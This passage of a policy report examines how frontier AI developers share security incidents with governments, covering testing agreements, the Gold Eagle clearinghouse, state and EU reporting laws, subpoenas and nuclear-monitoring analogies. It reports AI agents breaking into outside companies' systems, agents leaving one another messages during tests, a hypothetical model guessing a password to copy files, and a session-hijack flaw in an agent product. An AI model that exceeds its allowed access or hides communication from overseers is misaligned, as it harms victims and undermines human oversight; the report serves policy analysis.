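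The new agreements cover research as well as testing before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need both these models and the public versions. If a model without safeguards can break into a test network and the public version refuses to try, officials know that only the refusals prevent the public from using that ability.

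These agreements cover xAI, which does not belong to the Forum. Amazon and Meta do belong, but they were not among the five companies with agreements in May.

Developers can get useful information back from governments. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's report. The Forum has published no comparable example.

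The UK AI Security Institute works in a similar way and has no legal power to demand a model. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards and versions of models without safeguards, and the institute sent back more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the company's protections against biological misuse. The institute also publishes some results, which competitors and other governments can use. Its April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, which Meserole cited to Congress, found that the model had the highest success rate per token across a range of autonomous tasks.

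Testers can only measure the model they receive, and the developer chooses which version to send and when. Testers with only the finished model would probably not have learned that OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages during internal tests unless OpenAI told them.

### Reports to the cybersecurity agency

A company that wants to report an attack rather than submit a model can go to the cybersecurity agency. In January 2025 the agency published a playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with companies and other governments. The agency described it as a guide to voluntarily sharing information on incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems. The playbook also sets out the legal protections for sharing and what the agency does with a report.

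Since then the agency has lost roughly a third of its staff. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that the agency never replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and that it did not get Claude Mythos Preview when other agencies first did. The president's budget proposed cutting up to $707 million more and up to 766 jobs, though the acting director, Nick Andersen, told employees he planned to hire more than 300 people. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to give threat intelligence to, and a playbook can't solve that problem if the people who handled the reports have left.

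Some experts doubted the agency's effectiveness even before the cuts. The White House has also given it a smaller part in AI policy. On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later the agency was still absent from public discussion of the group. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) thought this could hurt the group's work with infrastructure operators.

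### A clearinghouse for software flaws

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. In July the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports.

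The clearinghouse exists because AI models now find flaws faster than people can repair them. If three developers point their models at the same open-source program, its volunteer maintainers may receive three reports of the same bug. Gold Eagle checks whether reported flaws are real, removes duplicates and helps decide which flaws are urgent. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by lawyers at Wiley Rein, Gold Eagle then discloses the flaws to vendors through VINCE, a platform at the Software Engineering Institute, home to CERT/CC. Companies still report ordinary flaws directly through VINCE and active attacks through other channels.

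For frontier developers, Gold Eagle mainly handles flaws that their models find in other people's software. That would include the flaw that OpenAI reported to JFrog, but not a jailbreak, an attacker's account details or a score on a biology test. Officials could still learn something about capabilities from the reports, because a developer that suddenly submits hundreds of serious flaws probably has a model that is good at finding them.

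Companies have reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw that has no fix yet. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail on how the government would protect companies that report. The NSA, which hacks foreign networks, helped form the clearinghouse, and the order contains no promise that the agency won't use a flaw before the vendor fixes it. Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether CISA 2015 covers them and, if that is unclear, to seek protection in the terms of participation.

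### Early access to models on private terms

The same order created a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The director of the NSA decides what counts as a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials and using classified tests of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If the model will, the developer can give the government access and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

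Under the order, the government could have up to 30 days of access before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners." Press reports usually describe this as access before public release, but the public might wait longer than those partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms, although officials might not have time to find much.

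Companies can't opt out of the NSA's role (Breaking Defense, 2026), but the order only requires the NSA to build the tests and set the threshold. The order does not let the agency demand an unreleased model, and it rules out using the framework as a licensing scheme.

The White House doesn't plan to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, so outsiders can't judge the terms. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials finished it by the August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

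There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them. That reason doesn't apply to the confidentiality terms or the rules for choosing partners, and a small developer needs those rules to decide whether to take part. Forlini's sources said several smaller companies had attended the August 4 meeting alongside Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a source who counted only a handful of companies there. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, while much of the industry still did not know which models it covered.

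Allied governments are in a similar position. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. If the United Kingdom does not qualify, its institute will have to keep negotiating access with each American developer.

### The planned AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) devoted to AI. The Department of Homeland Security, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director's office were to set it up so that companies could share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. Cybersecurity Dive notes that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry sector. AI companies would probably exchange warnings there and brief officials,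 who could then alert hospitals or utilities.

On February 3, 2026, Andersen told reporters that the plan was still a "pre-decisional memo" with several options and that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that he was trying to balance government and industry leadership and did not want to duplicate private efforts. He also hoped to get the design right so that companies wouldn't later feel they needed their own parallel group.

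The center does not appear to have opened. In July, CyberScoop's page on the subject had no story newer than Andersen's remarks, and the administration doesn't seem to have announced a launch since. A private organization announced an "AI-ISAC" at Kennedy Space Center in October 2025, in a press release that KTLA carried as *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025). It is separate from the government's project.

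### ANCHOR-CI and the missing legal shield

Companies and officials also need somewhere to discuss threats at length. For almost two decades they used the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which the Department of Homeland Security closed in March 2025. About 15 months later the department replaced it with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure, or ANCHOR-CI.

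*CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the four kinds of council in ANCHOR-CI. Some represent established sectors such as energy, others deal with threats that affect several sectors, regional councils handle local risks, and the rest are for industries that don't fit any sector. Frontier developers would fit most naturally in the last kind, because AI is not one of the 16 sectors that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The framework will run for two years unless the secretary of homeland security extends it.

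The old council gave participants liability protection, so executives could discuss an incident as a group with less worry about antitrust suits or regulators. The new charter omits this protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, had urged the department in February, before the charter appeared, to explain how the new protections would compare with the old ones.

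CISA 2015 partly fills the gap when someone shares a threat indicator at a meeting. It helps much less when developers and utilities discuss what next year's models may be able to do to a power grid. That is the discussion they most need to have, and the kind that will most worry their lawyers.

### Existing channels or a new center

Meserole argues against creating new institutions because companies and officials already trust the people they work with, and building on those relationships is faster. He wants policymakers to make sure CAISI, the Forum's exchange and the established ISACs can all handle information about frontier models. Existing centers have begun to work with developers. In September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments, but the pilot aims to help those governments use AI for defense, not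 to warn them about flaws in models.

The record so far supports him on speed. Gold Eagle, which uses an existing platform, was receiving reports within about six weeks of the executive order. The AI-ISAC, a new institution, was apparently still only a plan 16 months after the Action Plan.

However, existing channels have not always kept officials informed. Meserole himself complained that policymakers knew too little about models' growing ability to hack, even though CAISI had had agreements with two leading developers since August 2024. Either the testers did not learn enough or what they learned did not reach the officials who needed it. And when Amazon found the Fable 5 jailbreak, it telephoned the administration.

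The Forum also lacks some of the companies whose evidence matters. The September advisory on distillation, quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, called for a response "spanning the U.S. government, private industry, and allied nations," which an exchange among six developers can't provide.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, proposed a larger change in August. It wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector and put the cybersecurity agency in charge of its security. Designation would give companies free services such as incident response and real-time threat intelligence (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The agency already manages eight other sectors and would have to take on this one with far fewer people. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security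 official, also predicted a turf war over who should lead.

A new center makes the most sense for sharing attackers' traces, because resellers and cloud companies hold much of the evidence and ISACs have long handled such data. It makes less sense for dangerous capabilities, because few people should see those findings and CAISI already has testers who can check them. The quickest improvement may be for the Forum's members to agree that a recipient can pass a warning to CAISI if the sender consents. That would require a change to their agreement and perhaps a lawyer's review, but no new institution.

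### What companies fear

Other people may be able to obtain information that a company gives to officials, because anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court ruled in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019) that this covers, at least, information that the owner keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer is therefore safer if it gets a written assurance before it sends anything. It would still have to argue that a jailbreak counts as commercial information, which is one reason Meserole asked for clearer rules on disclosure.

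Regulators may also use what companies share. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House launches Gold Eagle AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) predicts that banking agencies could add the initiative to their requirements for banks. A bank that ignored a warning from Gold Eagle might then have to explain why to an examiner. Developers face a similar risk if a voluntary report shows that they knew of a flaw months before they fixed it. The executive order gives them little protection because it creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so any binding promise has to come from a statute or a signed agreement.

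The fear of export controls came true in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used them against Fable 5 ten days after the president signed the executive order. The order's ban on licensing didn't prevent this, because it limits only what officials can do under the order's own section on frontier models. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a developer that tells it about a dangerous ability is telling the department that can restrict its product. The developer has to rely on the terms of its agreement to keep its disclosures separate from decisions about restrictions.

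Export law can also make sharing risky. The United States treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even when it happens inside the country. A company that wants to send technical details of a dangerous ability to the UK institute, or to a competitor with foreign engineers, must first work out whether those details are controlled.

Still, Anthropic could not have protected itself by staying silent, because the finding that led to the shutdown came from Amazon. Other developers seem to have concluded that cooperation was safer. According to Forlini, OpenAI worked closely with the government before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave officials early access to a cybersecurity model later that month. The two companies may have trusted the officials more than Anthropic did by then, or they may have wanted to avoid a similar order.

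The White House task force discussed some of these fears on November 12. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, members considered how infrastructure operators could disclose flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Vice chair Emil Michael described progress on national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information.

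## What governments can demand by law

Companies choose what to mention in voluntary briefings, but California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to report certain incidents by a deadline, and several authorities can demand documents a company would rather keep private. The United States has no comparable federal law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, writes that bipartisan bills in Congress would require incident reports and independent audits, but none had become law by late November 2026.

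### Three reporting laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from Wiley Rein, the final text moved closer to California's law but kept a much shorter deadline.

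The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident," and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same four:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
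- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These definitions leave out some events that officials would probably want to know about. For example, neither state appears to require a report if a foreign spy agency steals the weights of the world's most capable model but has not yet hurt anyone with them.

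The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the Commission, sets a different reporting deadline for each type of harm. Most of the Forum's members signed the Code, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not, so it has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

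| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any of the four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure or, under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts supporting a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred; the same 24-hour rule | Under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
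| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for 24-hour notices | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the same rule for 24-hour notices | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law | Exempt from the state's public records law | Article 78 of the Act protects trade secrets and other confidential information |
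| Onward sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | National authorities; foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large developers only | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
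| Official summary | Anonymized, every year from January 2027 | Anonymized, every year from January 2028 | None required by the Code |

The state penalties are small. California's maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, while the European Union could fine a developer with annual revenue of €10 billion up to €300 million, or 3%.

None of these laws requires a developer to warn other developers, and none lists companies among those with whom officials may share a report. Incident reports therefore can't replace the Forum's exchange. New York's new office may consider further requirements, including some on "sharing plans and protocols," but the law doesn't specify what these would contain.

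Both states can also let developers comply by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. Only New York would still require a copy of each report, so California's officials could stop receiving reports if the White House task force's work led to such a standard.

### One break-in under three laws

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer tests the hacking ability of an unreleased model. The model finds an internet connection that the staff had overlooked, guesses a password and copies files from an outside company's server. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer discovers the break-in on March 8 while reviewing its logs.

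In California, only the fourth kind of incident could apply, because the others require injury, death or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth kind covers unreleased models, but the model must have deceived its developer. Using an open connection may not count as deception, though the model's disguising its traffic might. The exclusion for tests may not apply, because the developer had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception. The behavior must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk," and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Many developers would probably conclude that they didn't have to report the break-in. If this developer decided that it did, it would have until March 23 to report it.

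New York's definition raises the same doubts, but the state's deadline would be March 11. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If the developer built and tested the model in California, lawyers could argue over whether running commands on a server in Manhattan counts as operating in New York.

The European rules are more likely to require a report. The Code counts cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches and applies throughout a model's life, including development before release. A company that had signed it would probably have to report by March 13. But the Act, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to certain harms to people's health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The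 list does not include cybersecurity breaches. Under the Code's terms, the Act's definitions prevail where the two conflict, so the developer could argue that copying a few files isn't serious harm to property.

The Code also doesn't specify how bad a breach must be to count as serious. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The developer might also dispute whether the Act covers a model it has never offered in Europe.

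All three deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. A developer that didn't check its logs until June would have nothing to report until then. Anthropic took about three months to notice its first break-in.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls this gap a mistake. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Monitoring would help developers notice break-ins sooner, but OpenAI doesn't ask for a duty to report them in the statement Engadget quotes.

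### What authorities have received

OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed incident reports with the European Union, according to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology. These appear to be the only publicly confirmed filings under the three laws, and the Commission has not published them. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought this was partly because the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

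Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has filed a report in California, because the reports are exempt from the public records law. The first official summary is due from January 1, 2027. If only one or two developers have filed by then, the state may have to omit most details to keep those developers anonymous.

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. Officials could learn more about dangerous capabilities from these summaries than from incident reports, though each developer writes its own. California's rules on passing reports to other agencies don't mention the summaries, whereas New York's office may share such summaries with other government bodies.

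### Demands for more information

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and used them before the end of the month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. In the first, the Commission asked leading developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. In the second, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

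On November 6 the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. It can ask these questions without showing that a reportable incident has happened. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can be fined, and if the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first but that the Commission could also open investigations.

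In the United States, the FTC confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the investigation began in the summer. Two weeks later the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, says the FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and plans to seek testimony from top executives.

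An FTC demand has no severity threshold, so it can cover far more than an incident report. The agency is looking for violations of consumer protection law, so it may compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew, which could include near misses, jailbreaks and warnings exchanged with competitors. The company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and the agency needs a court order to enforce one. The FTC generally has to keep the documents from the public, but it may give them to Congress. It also enforces antitrust law, and a search for safety records could turn up conversations with competitors about prices or release dates.

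Congressional committees can subpoena documents and testimony on subjects that Congress could legislate on, as the Supreme Court confirmed in McGrain v. Daugherty (1927). They usually begin with a letter or an invitation, which a company can decline. Committees have already received useful information without subpoenas, including OpenAI's memo on distillation and Meserole's testimony. A company has less control over documents it gives a committee than over an incident report, because it can't automatically refuse a subpoena to protect trade secrets and the committee can publish what it receives.

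### Records held by the Forum

An authority that wanted to see warnings exchanged through the Forum could demand each member's copies, and it might also go to the Forum directly. The FTC, for example, can send a civil investigative demand to any person or association it believes has relevant information. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency also plans to subpoena "third-party organizations," which Engadget describes as AI companies, but neither outlet names them.

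The Forum's non-profit status probably wouldn't protect it from the FTC. In California Dental Association v. FTC (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC has authority over a non-profit that brings substantial economic benefits to its for-profit members. A congressional committee could probably obtain the Forum's records too. In Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund (1975), the Court refused to block a Senate subcommittee's subpoena to a bank for the records of an organization that banked there.

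The European Commission's power under the AI Act is narrower, because it covers requests to companies that provide models, and the Forum provides none. In a competition case, the Commission can question associations of companies, though it might struggle to enforce a request against an American non-profit. The reporting sections of the California and New York laws give officials no power over industry bodies.

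No court or agency appears to have decided whether an authority can obtain the records of an exchange between AI developers. The Forum hasn't said publicly whether it keeps copies of submissions, how long it keeps them, or what its agreement requires if it receives a subpoena. CISA 2015 limits how agencies may use threat indicators they receive from companies, but it doesn't clearly protect records that companies share only with one another. Until someone settles these questions, a cautious company has to assume that officials may read anything it sends through the exchange.

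### Whether reporting duties discourage sharing

Under all three laws, a developer's duty to report depends on what it knows about incidents involving its own models. A developer that tells competitors about a reportable incident already had to report it, and competitors that only hear about it don't have to report anything. The laws therefore don't directly create the problem that the Frontier Model Forum fears, in which companies share less because taking part in an exchange obliges them to report.

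A warning could still start a reporting deadline indirectly. If one developer sends a competitor evidence that the competitor's model has caused a reportable incident, the competitor might then have enough facts for a "reasonable belief" under New York law, and only 72 hours to report. The warning also leaves a dated record of what the sender knew, which an attorney general could use if the sender had reported an incident of its own too late. Company lawyers might respond by delaying warnings or keeping details out of them.

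The Forum's concern is therefore reasonable, but lawmakers could deal with much of it by giving the recipient of a warning a few days to check its own records before the deadline starts to run. They should be more cautious about barring the use of the sender's messages as evidence, since that would mainly help companies that report late.

The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has finished its analysis. The laws mostly avoid this problem. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The EU Code asks for basic facts first, then updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies don't have to explain the root cause in the first report. The Code also recognizes that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of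 wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

The events of 2026 make the Forum's call for narrow definitions harder to accept. SB 53's narrow definition did not cover OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, and it probably did not cover the other developers' break-ins either, since none is known to have injured anyone. The California Legislature had passed the law partly because it found that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient to protect the public. Google's delay in confirming Gemini's break-ins supports that finding.

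Mandatory reports go mainly to officials, who then decide whether anyone else needs to know. The reports are confidential, and the state summaries are annual and anonymous. In 2026 the public learned about the break-ins from victims, journalists and the developers, and might not have learned much sooner under mandatory reporting. Public notice would need a separate rule, such as a requirement to publish a short account once the victim has secured its systems.

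California could also require a report whenever a model enters an outside organization's systems without permission, even if nobody is hurt. That requirement would be specific enough to meet the Forum's objection to vague definitions. The reports also shouldn't overwhelm officials, since such break-ins were very rare in Anthropic's test runs. Failed attempts and other near misses could stay in the voluntary exchange.

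## Linking company channels to international monitoring

A report that a developer files in California or Brussels may never reach officials elsewhere, even though an escaped AI agent can break into computers in any country. No international body monitors frontier AI developers today. Other industries share safety information across borders, and the Frontier Model Forum names aviation and nuclear energy as fields the AI industry could learn from. The most ambitious such system monitors for nuclear tests.

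### Watching for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion. It has not entered into force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, the CTBTO, an organization in Vienna, already runs the treaty's monitoring system. The planned system has 321 stations and 16 laboratories around the world, and about nine-tenths of them are working. Some stations measure tremors in the ground, and others detect sound waves in the oceans or the air. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* also provides for 80 stations that sample the air for radioactive material, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear.

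The stations send their measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna, where analysts combine them. A tremor that travels 8 kilometers a second reaches a station 800 kilometers away after 100 seconds and one 1,600 kilometers away after 200. With enough arrival times, analysts can work out where and when the explosion happened. According to the CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, all member states receive the location, time, depth and magnitude within hours, and later hear of any radioactive traces. They can also get the underlying measurements through secure accounts. The CTBTO gives outside researchers data only under contract and only for scientific projects it considers viable.

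The analysts in Vienna describe what the instruments recorded without accusing anyone, and each government judges for itself whether the event was a nuclear test.

Host countries own and operate the stations, so a host can cut off its own data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test range released radiation, several Russian air-sampling stations stopped transmitting. Russia said sharing the data was voluntary. But no country can switch off its neighbors' stations. North Korea has never signed the treaty and hosts no station, yet the system detected all six of its nuclear tests. Member states can also tell when parts of the network stop working. During the COVID-19 pandemic, they received a weekly summary of its condition (CTBTO (2022)).

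### Nuclear operators and airlines

Nuclear power companies founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its members run nearly all the world's commercial nuclear plants, including those in Russia, China and the United States. When a pump fails or a worker makes a dangerous mistake, the plant's operator writes a report, and WANO passes the lessons to other operators in confidence. If several reports point to the same serious problem, WANO issues recommendations. Teams from other companies visit each plant every few years and check, among other things, whether it has followed the recommendations. The Forum's exchange has no known equivalent of these visits.

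Governments have a parallel system, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs with the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. In each participating country a coordinator, usually at the nuclear regulator, submits reports on events that other countries could learn from. Regulators and operators can read the reports, while the public gets periodic summaries. A separate 1986 convention requires governments to notify the IAEA and affected countries quickly if an accident could spread radiation across a border. WANO and the IAEA have agreed to cooperate, but this doesn't turn operators' confidential reviews into government reports. A government can meet its duties to the IAEA without learning everything its operators have told one another.

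Airlines record thousands of measurements on every flight. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, requires governments to run voluntary reporting systems for hazards and to protect the people who report them. Governments must also tell ICAO about accidents and serious incidents involving larger aircraft.

In the United States, NASA has collected voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics since 1976, partly because pilots were afraid to confess mistakes to the aviation regulator. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions. They send back the part of the form with the reporter's name and put an anonymous version in a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. MITRE, a non-profit research company, combines flight data from many airlines. It can tell them that crews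 often descend too steeply at a certain airport without revealing which airlines they work for.

| System | Who owns the sensor | Who can withhold data | Who sees the raw record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban monitoring | Countries that host stations | A host country, for its own stations only | All member states |
| WANO | Nuclear operators | The operator | The operator and visiting reviewers; other operators get the lessons |
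| IAEA reporting | Nuclear operators | The operator or the national coordinator | The operator and often its regulator; other countries get a written report |
| Aviation | Airlines | The airline, for voluntary data; governments must report serious accidents | The airline, its data host and, after an accident, investigators |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | The developer | The developer; other members get what it submits |

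### Detection without the suspect's help

Unlike the others, the test-ban system can detect an event without help from whoever caused it. A seismometer in Japan records a North Korean test whether or not North Korea admits to it. The Forum's exchange contains only what a member has noticed and decided to share. Nuclear operators and airlines also report on themselves, but they would struggle to hide a major accident. In 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced anything.

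An international body could therefore learn much less from a company's silence than from a seismometer that detects nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a particular developer had a serious incident this year. If an independent system that detects 95% of such incidents has found none, the chance falls to about 1%. If the body instead relies on the developer's reports, and the developer notices only half of its incidents and reports half of those, silence lowers the chance only to about 16%.

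Unlike seismometers, company channels can give early warning. A developer can report a new jailbreak or odd behavior in a test before anyone gets hurt, whereas a seismometer records only an explosion that has already happened. But a government couldn't rely on company reports to verify that a developer had kept a promise, such as not training a model beyond a certain ability, and could rely on them even less to verify that a rival country had kept one.

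There are a few ways to monitor AI independently of its developers. Hugging Face noticed and announced the attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Cloud companies and government testers can also find things that a developer has missed or concealed. Satellites can photograph a large data center, but the pictures don't show what its computers are training. A dangerous model that stayed on its developer's own machines might leave no outside trace. To verify a promise about such a model, an international body would need inspections, access to records, or measuring equipment that the developer couldn't tamper with.

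### What international bodies receive now

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, but not China, formed an international network in November 2024. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They test models together and compare methods, for example by checking whether a safety test gives similar results in different languages. The American and British institutes also receive models from developers, but under their own agreements. The network hasn't announced any way to pool the results of their tests or receive warnings from companies. If the British institute found a flaw in an unreleased American model, it would probably need the developer's permission before telling the Japanese institute.

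The OECD, an organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents compiled from news reports. Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026, but because the monitor depends on the press, it could not have listed this until September. In February 2025 the OECD published a common format for incident reports with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Governments can use the format to describe incidents in the same terms, but it doesn't oblige anyone to send the OECD a report. The OECD also publishes voluntary statements in which companies, including several Forum members, describe their procedures for managing risk. A company is unlikely to mention an unfixed flaw in these statements.

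The newest channel that could receive information from companies is between the United States and China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system to Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, and the two governments announced a channel a few days later, after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a dialogue about risks and benefits. The statements are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* notes that neither government explained what counts as an incident, how the channel would work or which agency would use it.

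Proposals from before the summit suggest what the channel would be for. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes notices about rogue AI anywhere in the world and about actions by autonomous systems that the other side could mistake for an attack. Christian Ruhl had suggested a similar channel in 2024, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*. His models were the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow and a 1971 agreement in which the US and Soviet governments promised to tell each other about nuclear accidents that might start a war. Such a channel can prevent a misunderstanding even if the two sides share no technical details.

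The channel does not appear to have carried any alerts by late November. In remarks released on November 11, Bessent still described it as something the two countries were developing, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) notes that he gave no start date. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither side explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

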